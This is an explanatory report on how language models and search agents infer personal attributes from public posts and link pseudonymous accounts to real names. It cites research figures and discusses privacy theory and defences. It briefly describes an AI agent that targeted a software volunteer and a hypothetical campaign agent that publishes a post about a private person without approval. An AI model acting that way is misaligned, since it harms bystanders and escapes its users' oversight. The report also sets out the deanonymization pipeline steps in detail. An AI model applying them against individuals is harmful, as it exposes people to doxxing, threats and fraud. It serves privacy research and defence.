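# How AI models can use a person's public posts to target them

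## How public posts become a means of harm

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can search the web while answering a question. Given a name or username, a model can gather a person's public posts (text, images and profile details visible to anyone, or to any logged-in user of a platform), draw conclusions from them and write something addressed to that person. People do this for ordinary reasons, such as preparing for a meeting, but someone can also do it to frighten, discredit or cheat a stranger, usually using material the stranger posted.

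Ines is an invented person who holds no public office and is unknown outside her town. Over two years she has written five posts under a pseudonym, all about things she would have told a stranger in a queue. She complained that roadworks had moved her bus stop, and in another post asked whether a retired greyhound could live with a cat. She shared a photograph of the cake for her son's seventh birthday, and later joked that night shifts in a hospital pharmacy had ruined her sleep. She also argued rather sharply, under a local news story, for a housing scheme that many of her neighbours hate.

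### Five steps from post to harm

A man who hates the housing scheme reads Ines's comment and decides to make her regret it. He finds her other posts, then infers a profile from them. Researchers call this attribute inference, which means using what a person wrote to work out facts they did not state. Ines never said that she is away from home several nights a week and asleep for much of the day, but he can infer both from her joke about her shifts.

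The third step is to identify or locate her, mostly by ruling out other people. Suppose the hospital pharmacy employs forty people. Ten of them work nights, three of those have a child in primary school, and one of the three owns a greyhound. Together these facts identify Ines, though none of them would alone. Combining facts works in much the same way in real populations. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites Latanya Sweeney's finding that zip code, birth date and gender are enough to single out 87% of the US population. Connecting an anonymous or pseudonymous account to a real identity is called deanonymization.

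The man then writes his message and sends it to Ines or her employer, or posts it publicly for the whole town to see.

Not every attack uses all five steps. A swindler can write to the username and never learn the name, while someone who already knows Ines's name can start there and work back to her posts. The chain is hard to interrupt because its first three steps look like research. The purpose shows only in the message, and sometimes not even there, since a swindler may also begin with a friendly note about greyhounds.

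### Which harms need true facts

The message can do several kinds of damage, and they differ in how much the sender has to get right.

| Harm | What the sender does | Role of true facts |
|---|---|---|
| Intimidation | Threatens Ines, or shows her how much he knows | A bare threat needs none; a few accurate details make it far more frightening |
| Doxxing | Publishes her identifying or locating details without her consent, usually to expose her to harm | Essential; a wrong address exposes somebody else |
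| Smear | Spreads a damaging story about her | None needed, though true details make a false story easier to believe |
| Impersonation | Writes or posts as Ines | Enough to pass for her |
| Extortion | Demands something and threatens exposure or other harm | A real secret works, and so does an invented one that she thinks others would believe |
| Fraud | Deceives her, or someone who trusts her, to get money or access | The central claim is false; true details make it credible |

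Calo's *The Boundaries of Privacy Harm* (2011) divides most privacy harms into two categories. Subjective harm is the unwanted perception of being watched, and objective harm is the unanticipated or coerced use of information about a person against that person. An intimidating message can cause subjective harm without a threat, just by mentioning Ines's greyhound and night shifts, but only if she notices that someone has been studying her. A fraudster needs her not to notice. Spear phishing, a deceptive message written for one target to obtain a click, money or secrets, succeeds when the personal detail looks like something the sender would naturally know.

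The meaning of "doxxing" is less settled than it appears in the table. Volokh and Bambauer note in *Free Speech and Doxing* that some US state doxxing statutes cover publishing a name or photograph, while others require something more specific, such as a home address or private phone number. They also describe a case in which a name was probably enough. In the 1960s, organisers of a civil rights boycott in Claiborne County, Mississippi, wrote down the names of Black shoppers who kept using white-owned stores and read the names aloud in churches. The lists contained no addresses, but Volokh guesses that in so small a community everyone already knew where everyone else lived.

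A model's answer is "doxxing-adjacent" when it gives no address but narrows down where or who someone is, as in "She probably works nights at the county hospital and lives along the northern bus route." A filter that looks for street addresses would not catch this. How much the answer gives away depends on who reads it. It is nearly useless to someone in another country, but a colleague may be able to identify her from it.

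### Retrieval, memorization and error

A model can get a detail from someone's public posts, such as a mention of a greyhound, in two ways. The first is retrieval, in which the model fetches outside material, such as web pages or posts, and uses it in its answer. The second is memorization. Training adjusts billions of numerical weights to fit a huge body of text, and some of that text can be recovered from the weights.

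For someone like Ines, retrieval is probably a greater danger than memorization. Five posts by an obscure user are unlikely to leave a recoverable trace in a model's weights, but a search can find what she wrote this morning. If Ines deletes a post, later searches will miss it unless somebody has kept a copy, but a model already trained on it won't change. A developer who tests a model with search off learns little about how it could be used against Ines with search on.

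However a model obtains facts about a person, it can infer more from them. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, describe two hops, one from a message to the facts it states and a second from those facts to conclusions the writer never stated. In their example, a woman asks a chatbot for help with an email requesting sick leave, and a model can plausibly infer her role at work, her relationship with her manager and something about her health. They note that controlling memorization and redacting names and numbers cannot fully address this, because the harm can arise without the model repeating any of the original text.

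Models also misidentify people. Their accuracy can be measured by precision, the share of claimed matches that are right, and recall, the share of true matches found. Suppose a model has to name the owners of ten anonymous accounts, each belonging to a different person. It names five owners, four of them correctly, and gives no answer for the rest. Its precision is 4 out of 5, or 80%, and its recall is 4 out of 10, or 40%. If it answers only when nearly certain, it might name two owners and get both right, which raises precision to 100% but cuts recall to 20%. If it guesses all ten and gets six right, both figures are 60%.

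Low recall leaves many account holders unidentified, while low precision means that someone uninvolved receives the threats meant for Ines. Lermen and colleagues had a web-searching model try to identify 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News from profiles stripped of direct identifiers. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, for 67% recall at 90% precision. These users had all linked their accounts to their real names, so they were easier to find than people who try to stay anonymous.

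### Why combining public facts can wrong someone

The example so far rests on the assumption that someone has wronged Ines even before a threat arrives. That assumption needs an argument because she published all the posts herself.

Part of the argument comes from a dispute about police records. In the 1980s journalists used the US Freedom of Information Act to ask the FBI for the "rap sheets" (histories of arrests, charges, convictions and imprisonment) of people allegedly involved in organised crime and improper dealings with a corrupt congressman. The FBI refused to release anything on the one person still living. An appeals court sided with the journalists, partly because the public could already see the individual entries at various points in local justice systems, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Reporters Committee* (1989). The Department of Justice's *Privacy Protection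 Under the Supreme Court's Reporters Committee Decision* (1989) explains that the Court found a strong privacy interest in the "practical obscurity" of such records, meaning the protection that information has because finding and combining it takes effort. The Court observed that nobody would have needed the Act to get the entries if they really had been freely available.

The ruling concerns what a government agency must hand over, so it gives Ines no claim against a private person with a search engine. It does establish a difference between information that anyone could have looked up and information that anyone can read in one place. The difference is the effort of gathering it, and AI models can now do that work cheaply. Lermen and colleagues spent between one and four dollars per profile in their web-search tests, and they argue that practical obscurity no longer protects pseudonymous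 users. They say the models use the same clues a skilled investigator would, but for less money.

Practical obscurity explains what protected Ines, and the privacy scholar Daniel Solove's idea of aggregation helps explain what she loses when that protection goes. Aggregation means gathering scattered information about one person. In a passage reproduced in the Open Rights Group's *A Taxonomy of Privacy*, Solove writes that a single piece of information reveals little, but the pieces combined "begin to form a portrait of a person", with new facts in it that the person did not expect anyone to learn. Ines disclosed a joke about sleep and a photograph of a cake, not a timetable of when she is away from her son. In *Against Privacy Essentialism*, Solove (2026) argues that most American courts miss this because they treat privacy as secrecy, so that any exposure ends it. He counts *Reporters Committee*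 and *Carpenter* (2018) as rare exceptions. In *Carpenter*, the Supreme Court held that people keep a privacy interest in the record of their movements even though they move about in public.

Aggregation doesn't explain every harm, though. Suppose Ines had once posted her address to a neighbours' group so that people could collect free tomato plants. A stranger who copies that post to a forum full of people angry about the housing scheme wrongs her without combining it with anything else. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity covers this case. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) tied privacy to the norms of the setting in which information passes from one party to another. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) specifies five things one has to know about any such flow: the sender, the recipient, the person the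 information is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it passes (in confidence, say, or with consent).

In the tomato plants example, the subject and the type of information stay the same while the sender, the recipients and the terms all change. When a model compiles a profile from the five posts, the type of information changes too, from small talk to a daily routine. Nissenbaum adds that she is increasingly persuaded by a colleague's proposal to include a sixth item, how the recipient uses the information, and this seems right for cases like this one. In her theory, breaking a norm creates only a presumption against the new flow, which its defender can overcome by showing that it better serves people's interests, wider ethical values or the purposes of the setting. A reporter who combines public records to expose a corrupt official may well meet that test, but the man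 with the grudge does not.

There is some evidence that people care about who receives information about them, as well as about its content. Monteiro and colleagues showed 18 regular ChatGPT users a total of 215 inferences drawn from their own conversations. The participants were more curious than distressed, and mostly comfortable with the chatbot's company using the inferences, but markedly less comfortable with advertisers or outside apps having them. The study was small and looked at private chats rather than public posts.

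### The reply that public information is free to use

Companies that collect data in bulk often argue that they may take anything public. Solove and Hartzog (2025), in *The Great Scrape*, identify this argument in statements by OpenAI and Clearview AI, which built a facial recognition tool from billions of photographs copied from the web. They object that "public" can mean widely known, officially designated as open, or "not private", and that a company relying on the last meaning assumes what it has to prove. Other customers in a pharmacy may glimpse what someone picks off the shelf, but that does not entitle everyone to a list of the person's purchases. Solove and Hartzog also concede that a ban on automated collection would cripple web search and hurt journalism and research.

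Volokh (2000) makes an argument that is harder to answer. In *Freedom of Speech and Information Privacy*, he says that a right to control what others communicate about you is a right to have the government stop them from speaking about you, which the First Amendment generally forbids. He accepts that people can be held to a promise of confidentiality, as a doctor can, but Ines's readers promised her nothing. He also worries that if courts accept reasons such as protecting dignity or preventing crime here, those reasons would justify many other restrictions on speech. Volokh and Bambauer add the political difficulty that people see naming someone to shame them as either doxxing or accountability, depending on whether they sympathise with the target.

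Volokh's argument against broad laws is strong, but it concerns only what the state may forbid. The man may still be wrong to assemble Ines's routine, and an AI company may still refuse to let its model assemble it for him. The argument is weakest against laws on threats, because the First Amendment does not protect a true threat, whatever information the sender used to write it. It is strongest against restrictions on searching and inferring, because the kind of search that finds Ines would also find a landlord with a record of cheating tenants.

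### Who sets the chain going

The man with the grudge is not always easy to stop. A model refuses all or part of a request when something in it looks wrong, but he can ask his questions in the same words as a curious neighbour.

A neighbour who is only curious can also cause harm. Suppose a parent at a local school wonders who wrote a comment about a housing scheme, asks a model, and shares the answer in a group chat of forty people. The parent means no harm, but the model has already found the posts, drawn inferences from them and identified the writer, and anyone in the chat can now send that person a hostile message.

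An agent, a model that takes a series of actions with tools such as searching, browsing and publishing, can carry out the whole process without anyone asking it to. An agent told to build support for the campaign against the housing scheme might come across Ines's comment, treat her as an obstacle, look her up and publish a post about her, much as an AI agent targeted a volunteer on matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts. The campaigners would never have made a request about Ines that a model could refuse, and unless they had arranged to approve posts beforehand, none of them would have read this one before it was published.

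## Inferring a profile from ordinary posts

A handful of posts about buses, cakes and greyhounds is of little use against anyone until someone works out what the posts imply. Long before chatbots existed, researchers trained programs to guess an author's age or sex from a piece of writing, but each program needed a large set of labelled examples for every attribute. A language model needs no special training. It already has general knowledge about towns, jobs and school calendars, so the same model can guess at almost anything a user asks about.

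### Three weak clues

Marek, another invented person, posts under a pseudonym and lives in one of his country's 200 towns. One morning he complains that fog has stopped the ferry and he will be late for work. In September he grumbles that the students are back and he can't get a seat in the library. Months later he jokes that he will have retired before the new tram line opens. Suppose that 20 of the 200 towns have a commuter ferry, five of those 20 have a university, and only one of the five is building a tram line. Together, the three posts identify Marek's town, even though he never named it.

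A model can do the same thing more systematically. *What Your Posts Reveal* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Argus, a system that first skims every post and notes possible clues without drawing conclusions. It then proposes hypotheses, such as "lives in a ferry town", and stores each one with the posts that support it. Next it looks for evidence that would settle a hypothesis, for instance by re-examining a photograph or searching the web or a map. If the evidence is good enough, Argus adds the hypothesis to the profile and can use it to support others. It drops a hypothesis that the evidence contradicts, and keeps one that is merely plausible in storage until another post bears on it. A hypothesis based on Marek's ferry complaint, for example, would stay in storage until he mentioned the students.

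Some systems also score their confidence in each conclusion. In *Social-HUMINT* (Casoria and Romano, 2026), the model rates every inference from 0 to 5 and gives its reasons. A score is useful because a clue can mislead. Marek, for example, might have written about the ferry while staying with his sister. If each of the three clues has a 90% chance of being about the town where he lives, and the chances are independent, the probability that all three are about that town is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. A clue about another town may also rule out his real town at the start.

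### The 2023 starting point

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first comprehensive test of language models on this task, and researchers still compare new systems with it. The team gave nine models the comments of 520 Reddit users, written between 2012 and early 2016, and asked for eight attributes, including age, income and location. In one example, a user mentions waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 infers that the user lives in Melbourne, where drivers make these turns.

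GPT-4 was the most accurate of the nine models. Its first guess was right 85.5% of the time, and the right answer was among its first three guesses about 95% of the time. It was right about users' sex 98% of the time and their location 86% of the time, but their income only 63% of the time. Staab and colleagues estimated that inferring these details with a model costs a hundredth as much as using human labellers and takes 1/240th of the time.

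GPT-4's answers counted as right when they agreed with those of the researchers, who had read the same histories and written down what they could infer. The researchers could search the web for the harder cases and see which forum each comment came from, while the models saw only the text. The researchers counted only the labels they were at least "quite certain" of, and they took the comments from forums where people were likely to reveal personal details. So the experiment shows that GPT-4 could nearly match a careful human reader on people who reveal a lot about themselves. It is weaker evidence about people who post rarely, and if a user lied about their age, both the model and the researchers would have got it wrong.

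### What newer systems find, and for how much

By 2026 researchers were testing systems that search, cross-check and keep notes, including Argus and a pipeline by Casoria and Romano. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that starts from a person's name and affiliation rather than from posts. In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) built a profiler that records which posts each inference is based on. The four sets of results can't be ranked against one another because the studies covered different people and used different standards of correctness.

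| Study | Whose data | Main models | Who decided what was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 30 computer scientists, then 30 volunteers from varied occupations | Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | The research team for the scientists; the volunteers for themselves |
| Peng and colleagues | 50 synthetic users with 500 posts and 1,569 images | Qwen3.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | A language model, comparing guesses with the planned answers |
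| Khan and colleagues | 208 Reddit users and 269 synthetic ones | GPT-4o | Labels that the Reddit users had shown beside their names; planned answers for the rest |
| Casoria and Romano | 14 cybersecurity professionals on Facebook and LinkedIn | GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 | The participants |

Chen and colleagues' agent repeatedly searches, discards results that look irrelevant or repetitive, reads the rest, and adds, updates or deletes entries in a list of facts. It then bases new searches on that list. Running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, it found about 96 facts per scientist, of which 93% were correct, for less than $3. Human experts found about 15 facts per person and made no mistakes, taking 18 minutes compared with the agent's 21. A version running on GPT-4o took five minutes and found 70 facts with 92% accuracy, but it refused in 30% of its runs.

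The agent clearly produces more statements, but about seven of the 96 in each profile (7%) are false. Nothing distinguishes these from the true ones, so anyone relying on a particular fact would still have to check it.

The experiment also suggests that retrieval matters more here than memorization. Without search, none of the five models tested got more than 7% of its facts right, even though the subjects were researchers with plenty of public pages. GPT-4o with search, but without the agent built around it, got 71% right. Scientists are unusually easy to look up, and Chen and colleagues describe the exposure they measured as a possible upper bound. But when they repeated the test on the more varied volunteers, using GPT-4.1, the agent found 68 facts per person in about six minutes, and the volunteers confirmed 92% of them.

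Casoria and Romano's pipeline cost even less, at about $0.16 per person. It took about eight and a half minutes per person and read no more than ten recent posts. It correctly extracted 711 stated facts, such as jobs and degrees, got 15 wrong and missed 25, for a precision of 98% and a recall of 97%. Participants rated its inferences about things they had not stated, such as their interests and tone of writing, 4.73 out of 5 on average.

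I would be wary of the second figure if it stood alone, since people readily accept flattering or vague descriptions of themselves.

In a harder test, participants ranked four ways someone might approach them, and the pipeline predicted their first choice 52% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess. All 14 participants came from a professional network in cybersecurity, so the result may not carry over to other people.

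### How much a correct guess exposes

In an accuracy figure, a correct guess at someone's city counts as much as a correct guess at their street. Chen and colleagues instead sort information into three levels by how much work it takes to obtain. An ordinary search turns up direct identifiers, such as an email address. Contextual inferences, such as inferring Melbourne from a hook turn, take some understanding of a single source. The deepest level, which they call aggregated mosaic information, appears in no single source. From one volunteer's posts about cafés and restaurants, the agent worked out a weekly routine between two cities, the location of the family home and a rough level of wealth. The 60 people surveyed rated the invasion of privacy as more severe at each deeper level, but they disagreed widely about whether looking into public information invades privacy at all.

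Peng and colleagues calculate a score for severity. Each private attribute has a sensitivity *s* from 1 to 5, which depends on the person. For example, an undercover police officer's occupation is more sensitive than a teacher's. Each guess gets a value *g* from 0 to 1 for how specific it is, with 0 for a wrong answer. The score is the sum of *g* × *s* over all the attributes, divided by the sum of *s*. Suppose Marek's posts reveal his address (sensitivity 4) and his hobby (sensitivity 1), and a model guesses the hobby exactly (*g* = 1) but only the city for the address (*g* = 0.5). Its score is (0.5 × 4 + 1 × 1) / 5, or 0.6, even though both guesses would be counted as correct in a plain tally.

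On this scale Argus scored 0.55. A single agent with the same search and image tools scored 0.44, and the gap was wider on attributes that required several posts, where the agent scored 0.39 and Argus 0.56. The tools alone are therefore not enough to match Argus, though Argus depends on them heavily. Its score fell to 0.42 without the part that runs the searches and image checks, the largest drop from removing any one part, and to 0.48 without the part that proposes hypotheses. When Peng and colleagues removed the step that verifies the evidence, the share of attributes that Argus got at least roughly right rose from 71% to 74%, but its severity score fell to 0.50 because it made more broad guesses and fewer precise ones.

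About 63% of the exposed attributes in this test required clues from more than one post. The researchers had a language model plan the users' lives and plant the clues, so this figure is not an estimate for real accounts, where posts are less orderly.

GraphProfiler gives a better idea of how clues are spread through a real history. It breaks each post into people, places, jobs, habits and the relations between them, and links each item to its post. It must cite the items behind each guess about an attribute. The Reddit users had written 93,591 comments in total. For these users, a typical guess about age cited 2.6% of the person's posts, and a typical guess about sex cited 3.1%. A model given only the cited posts recovered the attribute 52% of the time, compared with 7.5% for the same number of posts picked at random. A few posts therefore carry much of the information, but in about half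 the cases they are not enough on their own.

### Wrong profiles

A profiler seldom returns "unknown". GraphProfiler produced a guess for every Reddit user, and about 15% of its guesses were wrong. In one synthetic case, it inferred a low income from posts about budgeting and part-time work. When the researchers deleted those posts and ran it again, it guessed "medium" instead of giving no estimate.

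Confidence scores are only a partial remedy. In Casoria and Romano's study, the scores were too low, averaging 4.05 while participants rated the same inferences at 4.73. Casoria and Romano advise using the scores to compare inferences, not as probabilities. Underconfidence is safer than overconfidence, but a model may not be underconfident when it has less information about a person. Accuracy also depends on the model. In one category of facts, Chen and colleagues' agent was right 98% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 21% with GPT-4.1.

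Some guesses that look like inferences are closer to stereotypes, and high overall accuracy can hide poor accuracy for minorities. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026) reports a test in which Anthropic's model Claude guessed authors' race from their posts with 79% accuracy. But 79% of the authors were White, so always answering "White" would have been about as accurate. Claude recognised 96% of the White authors and did little better than chance on everyone else.

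Access to the web doesn't necessarily make a model's guesses more accurate. The models in *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025) guessed account holders' gender and politics about as accurately for suspended accounts as for active ones, apparently because they relied largely on names. Anyone who assumed that such a model had studied a person's posts would trust its answer far too much.

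A different kind of error occurs when two people share a name. The system described in *mimeo* (2026), which compiles experts' public work for use by AI agents, first runs a web search to check whether a name is ambiguous, because it might otherwise merge an economist with a basketball coach. Even a careful check may not find enough information to decide. In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026), an agent reviewed 100 matches between names and their English versions and gave a verdict on only 69. It mostly held back on obscure names and on names shared by several people or places. Its verdict agreed with the reference answer in 64 of the 69 cases, and the few disagreements mostly involved namesakes. The agent was right to hold back, but someone with a grudge may not want a tool that does so.

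False profiles can do as much damage as true ones. Suppose a model combines Ines's night shifts with her son's seventh birthday and concludes that she leaves a small child alone at night. In fact, her mother sleeps at the flat. If the man with the grudge spreads the story, the accurate details about her job and her son will make it believable. To refute it, Ines would have to tell strangers who looks after her son and when, which she had never made public. Some ChatGPT users in the study by Monteiro and colleagues wanted to correct or remove inferences that misrepresented them. Ines can't do either, because she doesn't know the profile exists until someone uses it.

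### Deleting and rewriting posts

Deleting the 3% of someone's posts that a guess rested on usually didn't stop GraphProfiler from making the guess again. Khan and colleagues tested this with 30 of the Reddit users, choosing attributes that GraphProfiler had already guessed correctly, so its success rate started at 100%. After they deleted the cited posts and rebuilt the record from what was left, GraphProfiler still succeeded 73.3% of the time. When they deleted the same number of random posts instead, it succeeded 88.3% of the time. With synthetic users, the figures were 66.4% and 80.9%.

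Deleting the right posts therefore defeated about a quarter of the guesses on Reddit, but only about 15 percentage points of that came from knowing which posts to delete. The drop after random deletion is surprisingly large for such a small loss of text. Part of it may occur because the model answers differently the second time. According to Khan and colleagues, the other guesses survived mainly because long histories contain substitute clues. Someone who deletes a remark about turning forty may leave behind posts about a school reunion, a teenage daughter and reading glasses.

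In principle, people can keep a post and rewrite it to remove clues about themselves. Simple redaction misses many of these clues. In a 2023 study, Staab and colleagues used a commercial tool to blank out places, names, dates and similar details, but GPT-4 still identified 55% of the locations, down from 86%. The redacted text kept local slang and mentions of habits. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024), from the same group, presents a method in which one model infers what it can about the writer and the results guide a rewrite. Across 13 models, this protected privacy better than commercial tools and kept the text more useful, and participants in a separate 50-person study preferred its rewrites. *GRASP* (2026) describes a version that repeats the cycle and checks after each round whether the text still reads well and means the same thing.

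People struggle to recognize what a model can infer from a comment and to rewrite the comment to prevent it. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 Americans short synthetic comments and asked which attributes a model could infer from them. The participants did only slightly better than chance. When told the answer and asked to rewrite the comment, they blocked the inference 28% of the time, compared with 50% for ChatGPT given the same instructions. Most people paraphrased, which rarely works because it leaves the clue in place. Making the wording vaguer or more general, or leaving something out, worked more often. One comment described the ghost of an executed monarch in a Munich palace. ChatGPT changed the building to "a famous palace" but kept the monarch and the ornate halls, and the city could still be inferred. One participant blocked the inference by writing about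 an executed man at a "local ghost story spot".

That participant also lost most of what made the comment interesting. Wang and colleagues found that successful rewrites generally moved further from the original meaning than failed ones, though often only slightly. The loss is greater when the clue is the point of the post. If Ines wants the council to put her bus stop back, she has to say which stop. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) argues that most anonymizers ignore this and proposes removing only the clues that the writer doesn't need, which would preserve Ines's message but leave her bus stop visible to everyone.

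Editing posts to hide these attributes also takes work. The Reddit users in Khan and colleagues' sample had written an average of 450 comments each. Changing 3% of them would mean finding and editing about 13 comments for every attribute, then running the profiler again to look for substitute clues, and repeating the process as new posts accumulate.

A writer can also add text that interferes with the attacker's model. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) combines rewriting with added text designed to make a model decline to answer. Chen and colleagues tried something similar by placing instructions or false facts on a personal page to distract their agent, which worked in at most 0.23% of attempts. This kind of defence depends on how the attacker's system reads the page, which the writer cannot see or control.

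Even a perfect rewrite changes only the copy that the writer controls. Web archives and mirror sites keep older versions, and anyone may have taken a screenshot. Much of the material that Chen and colleagues' agent found came from universities and other organisations that had written about the person, and three quarters of the volunteers discovered information that had gone online without their consent. The researchers helped some of them send erasure requests, and the publishers took down the original pages and later copies. But a person can get a page removed this way only if they know about it and the publisher agrees. If Ines deleted all five of her posts, a colleague's photograph of the pharmacy's night team, with her name in the caption, would still be online.

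## Linking a pseudonymous account to a real name

The photograph of the pharmacy's night team endangers Ines because it puts her name next to a fact that she posted under a pseudonym. An attacker can infer a great deal from a pseudonymous account, but can link it to a person only if some of the same facts also appear beside a real name, perhaps on a staff page or in a professional profile. The attacker has to find these shared facts and judge whether the match could be a coincidence.

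### The Netflix Prize attack

Computers could link pseudonymous records to real people long before language models, if the facts came in a table. Netflix once published the film ratings of 500,000 subscribers for a data mining contest, leaving out their names but keeping the date of each rating. *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) showed that someone who knew between two and eight of a subscriber's ratings could often find that person's whole record, even if the dates were off by two weeks and a few of the ratings were wrong. The researchers also used public information from the Internet Movie Database to identify the Netflix records of some known users, which revealed their apparent political preferences.

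The attack works because most people have watched something unusual. Suppose one subscriber in 1,000 has rated a certain silent comedy, and one in 1,000 has rated a certain documentary about bridges. If the two tastes are unrelated, only one subscriber in a million has rated both, so someone who has rated both is probably the only one among 500,000 subscribers. Popular films rule out far fewer people, so the program gave them less weight. The program also had to be able to return no match, because the data covered only about an eighth of Netflix's subscribers and the person might not be in it.

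Forum posts are unstructured text. Someone who writes "I fell asleep before the second murder" has reviewed a film without giving a title or a score, and until recently a person had to read the post to interpret it. Lermen and colleagues think pseudonymous accounts largely escaped such attacks because this work required skilled investigators, who were too expensive to use on anyone but valuable targets.

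A language model can read the post and compare it with others without a purpose-built program. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) repeated the Netflix attack with general-purpose agents, giving them plain instructions to compare films, ratings and dates. The agents had to find each target among 1,000 subscribers, a much smaller pool than in the original attack. With only two slightly inaccurate ratings, GPT-5 found the right record 79.2% of the time, compared with 56.0% for the 2008 method and 53.3% for Claude 4.5. With eight ratings, all three were right at least 97% of the time. So language models are not reliably better than the old program when the data is already in a table, and their main advantage is that they can also work from ordinary writing.

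### Extract, search, reason, calibrate

Lermen and colleagues adapted the Netflix attack to ordinary writing by using language models at four stages. An attacker might want to know which of 50,000 professional profiles belongs to Marek, who posts about ferries and trams under a pseudonym.

The attacker first uses a model to extract facts from the target's posts. The model discards remarks that reveal nothing about him and lists the rest as short descriptions, preferring lasting details, such as his ferry commute, to temporary ones, such as a cold.

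Software then converts the list into an embedding, a long series of numbers calculated so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. For example, "takes the boat to work" ends up near "ferry commuter", though the phrases share no words. A computer can quickly compare Marek's numbers with those of all 50,000 profiles and keep the hundred closest matches.

A close embedding suggests a match but doesn't prove it, so in the reasoning stage a model reads the hundred profiles and either chooses the most likely match or rejects them all. A more capable model then compares the chosen profile with Marek's. This check might show, for example, that the candidate moved away before the tram works began. Reading all 50,000 profiles this carefully would cost far too much, so the search narrows them down first.

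In the last stage, calibration, the model gives each proposed match a confidence score, and the attacker accepts only matches that meet a minimum score. A higher minimum should raise precision but lower recall.

Lermen and colleagues tested this method on three kinds of matching, each time against an adaptation of the Netflix attack.

| What they matched | Candidates | Netflix-style recall at 99% precision | Language-model recall at 99% precision | Language-model recall at 90% precision |
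|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts | About 89,000 | 0.1% | 45.1% | 54.2% |
| Posts in different Reddit film communities | 9,781 | 0% | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| Earlier and later halves of a Reddit history | 10,000 | 0.2% | 38.4% | 67.3% |

The LinkedIn test started from 987 named people and looked for their Hacker News accounts, as someone might to find what a colleague posts under a pseudonym. Extraction and search alone recovered 4.4% of the accounts at 99% precision, so nearly all the gain came from models reading the shortlist. The 45.1% figure is approximate, because the team's analysis of pool size gives 33.0% for the same pool and precision. At 90% precision, recall fell only from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000. Lermen and colleagues extrapolate this to about 45% for a million candidates.

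The attack worked much less well in the film test. This test covered Reddit users who posted both in the main film forum and in at least one of five smaller ones, and treated each user's two sets of posts as separate accounts. The method could use only each account's film reviews, and nearly half the users had discussed just one film in both accounts. At 90% precision, it matched 3% of the users with one film in common and 48% of those with ten or more. Someone who uses an account only to discuss a hobby is therefore hard to match at first, but becomes easier to match as they post more.

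For the third test, the team split each user's whole Reddit history in two and left out a year in between. This resembles someone who abandons an account and starts a new one while keeping the same job, home town and opinions.

### Identifying people on the open web

In those tests, the right account was always in the pool. An attacker on the open web has no such list, and neither did the agent that searched for the 338 Hacker News users. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and abstained in 86 cases. It did less well on two small groups of Reddit users. Of 25 who posted in academic forums, it named 13 correctly and 5 wrongly. Of 36 who posted in a forum about software careers, it named only 9 correctly and 1 wrongly, probably because many of their posts discussed software in general terms without mentioning a particular employer or project.

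All these people had put their names online themselves. A more realistic test used interviews that Anthropic published in December 2025 after redacting some details. The 1,250 interviews, 125 of them with scientists, were about how people use AI at work. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) was the first to show that an agent could link some of these interviews to real people. Li found 24 scientists who had discussed a published work, then had a web-searching agent propose matching publications and rate its confidence in each. Seven transcripts received a top-rated match, and Li accepted six after checking them by hand. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50. A match to a paper with several authors only narrows the interviewee down to that group, but some of the matches were theses, which have a single author.

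Lermen and colleagues later ran their own agent on 33 of the scientists. It named 11, but the team rejected two of the names because the interview transcripts contradicted those people's academic records. The nine they accepted are 27% of the 33 scientists and 7% of the 125 interviewed. Ko and colleagues separately confirmed six identities but could not tell whether these were the same six as Li's. All three counts depend on the researchers' judgement, since none of the teams had a list of the right answers.

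The share is smaller still across all occupations. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification (2026)* reports that Li's method found verifiable evidence pointing to a specific person or small group in 53 of the 1,250 transcripts, or about 4%. Most people's work probably leaves no public record as detailed as a scientific paper.

A transcript can embarrass or harm a participant whom an agent identifies. Some scientists admitted doubts about their technical skills or criticised their collaborators, and others described uses of AI that an employer or journal might forbid. In several cases, the AI interviewer's follow-up questions drew out the details that made the project recognisable. Li asked Anthropic to take the dataset down and obtain new consent. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and that it had advised them to leave out identifying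 details if they wanted anonymity. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But its interviewer had told participants from the general workforce that nothing they shared would be personally attributed to them.

### Why the test accounts were easy to match

To check whether a model has correctly identified an account's owner, researchers need to know who the owner is, and people who hide their identities don't reveal this. Lermen and colleagues therefore started with Hacker News users who had linked their accounts to LinkedIn, and had a model remove directly identifying details. The model deleted the users' names, usernames and personal web addresses, and described unique projects in general terms, but left in universities, colleagues' names, local businesses and hobbies. Someone trying to hide their identity would have left out much of this.

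Splitting one Reddit history into two avoids relying on people who advertise their names, but both halves come from someone behaving as a single user. A person with an official account and a secret one may write quite differently in each. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that both methods may overstate recall. Readers of their online plain-language summary raised the same objection, and one judged the interview test the closest to a proper test because Anthropic had already redacted the transcripts.

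The models may also have seen some of the Reddit and Hacker News posts in training. Lermen and colleagues point out that recall improved with more reasoning effort, which memorization alone would not explain. Memorization could still account for part of the result.

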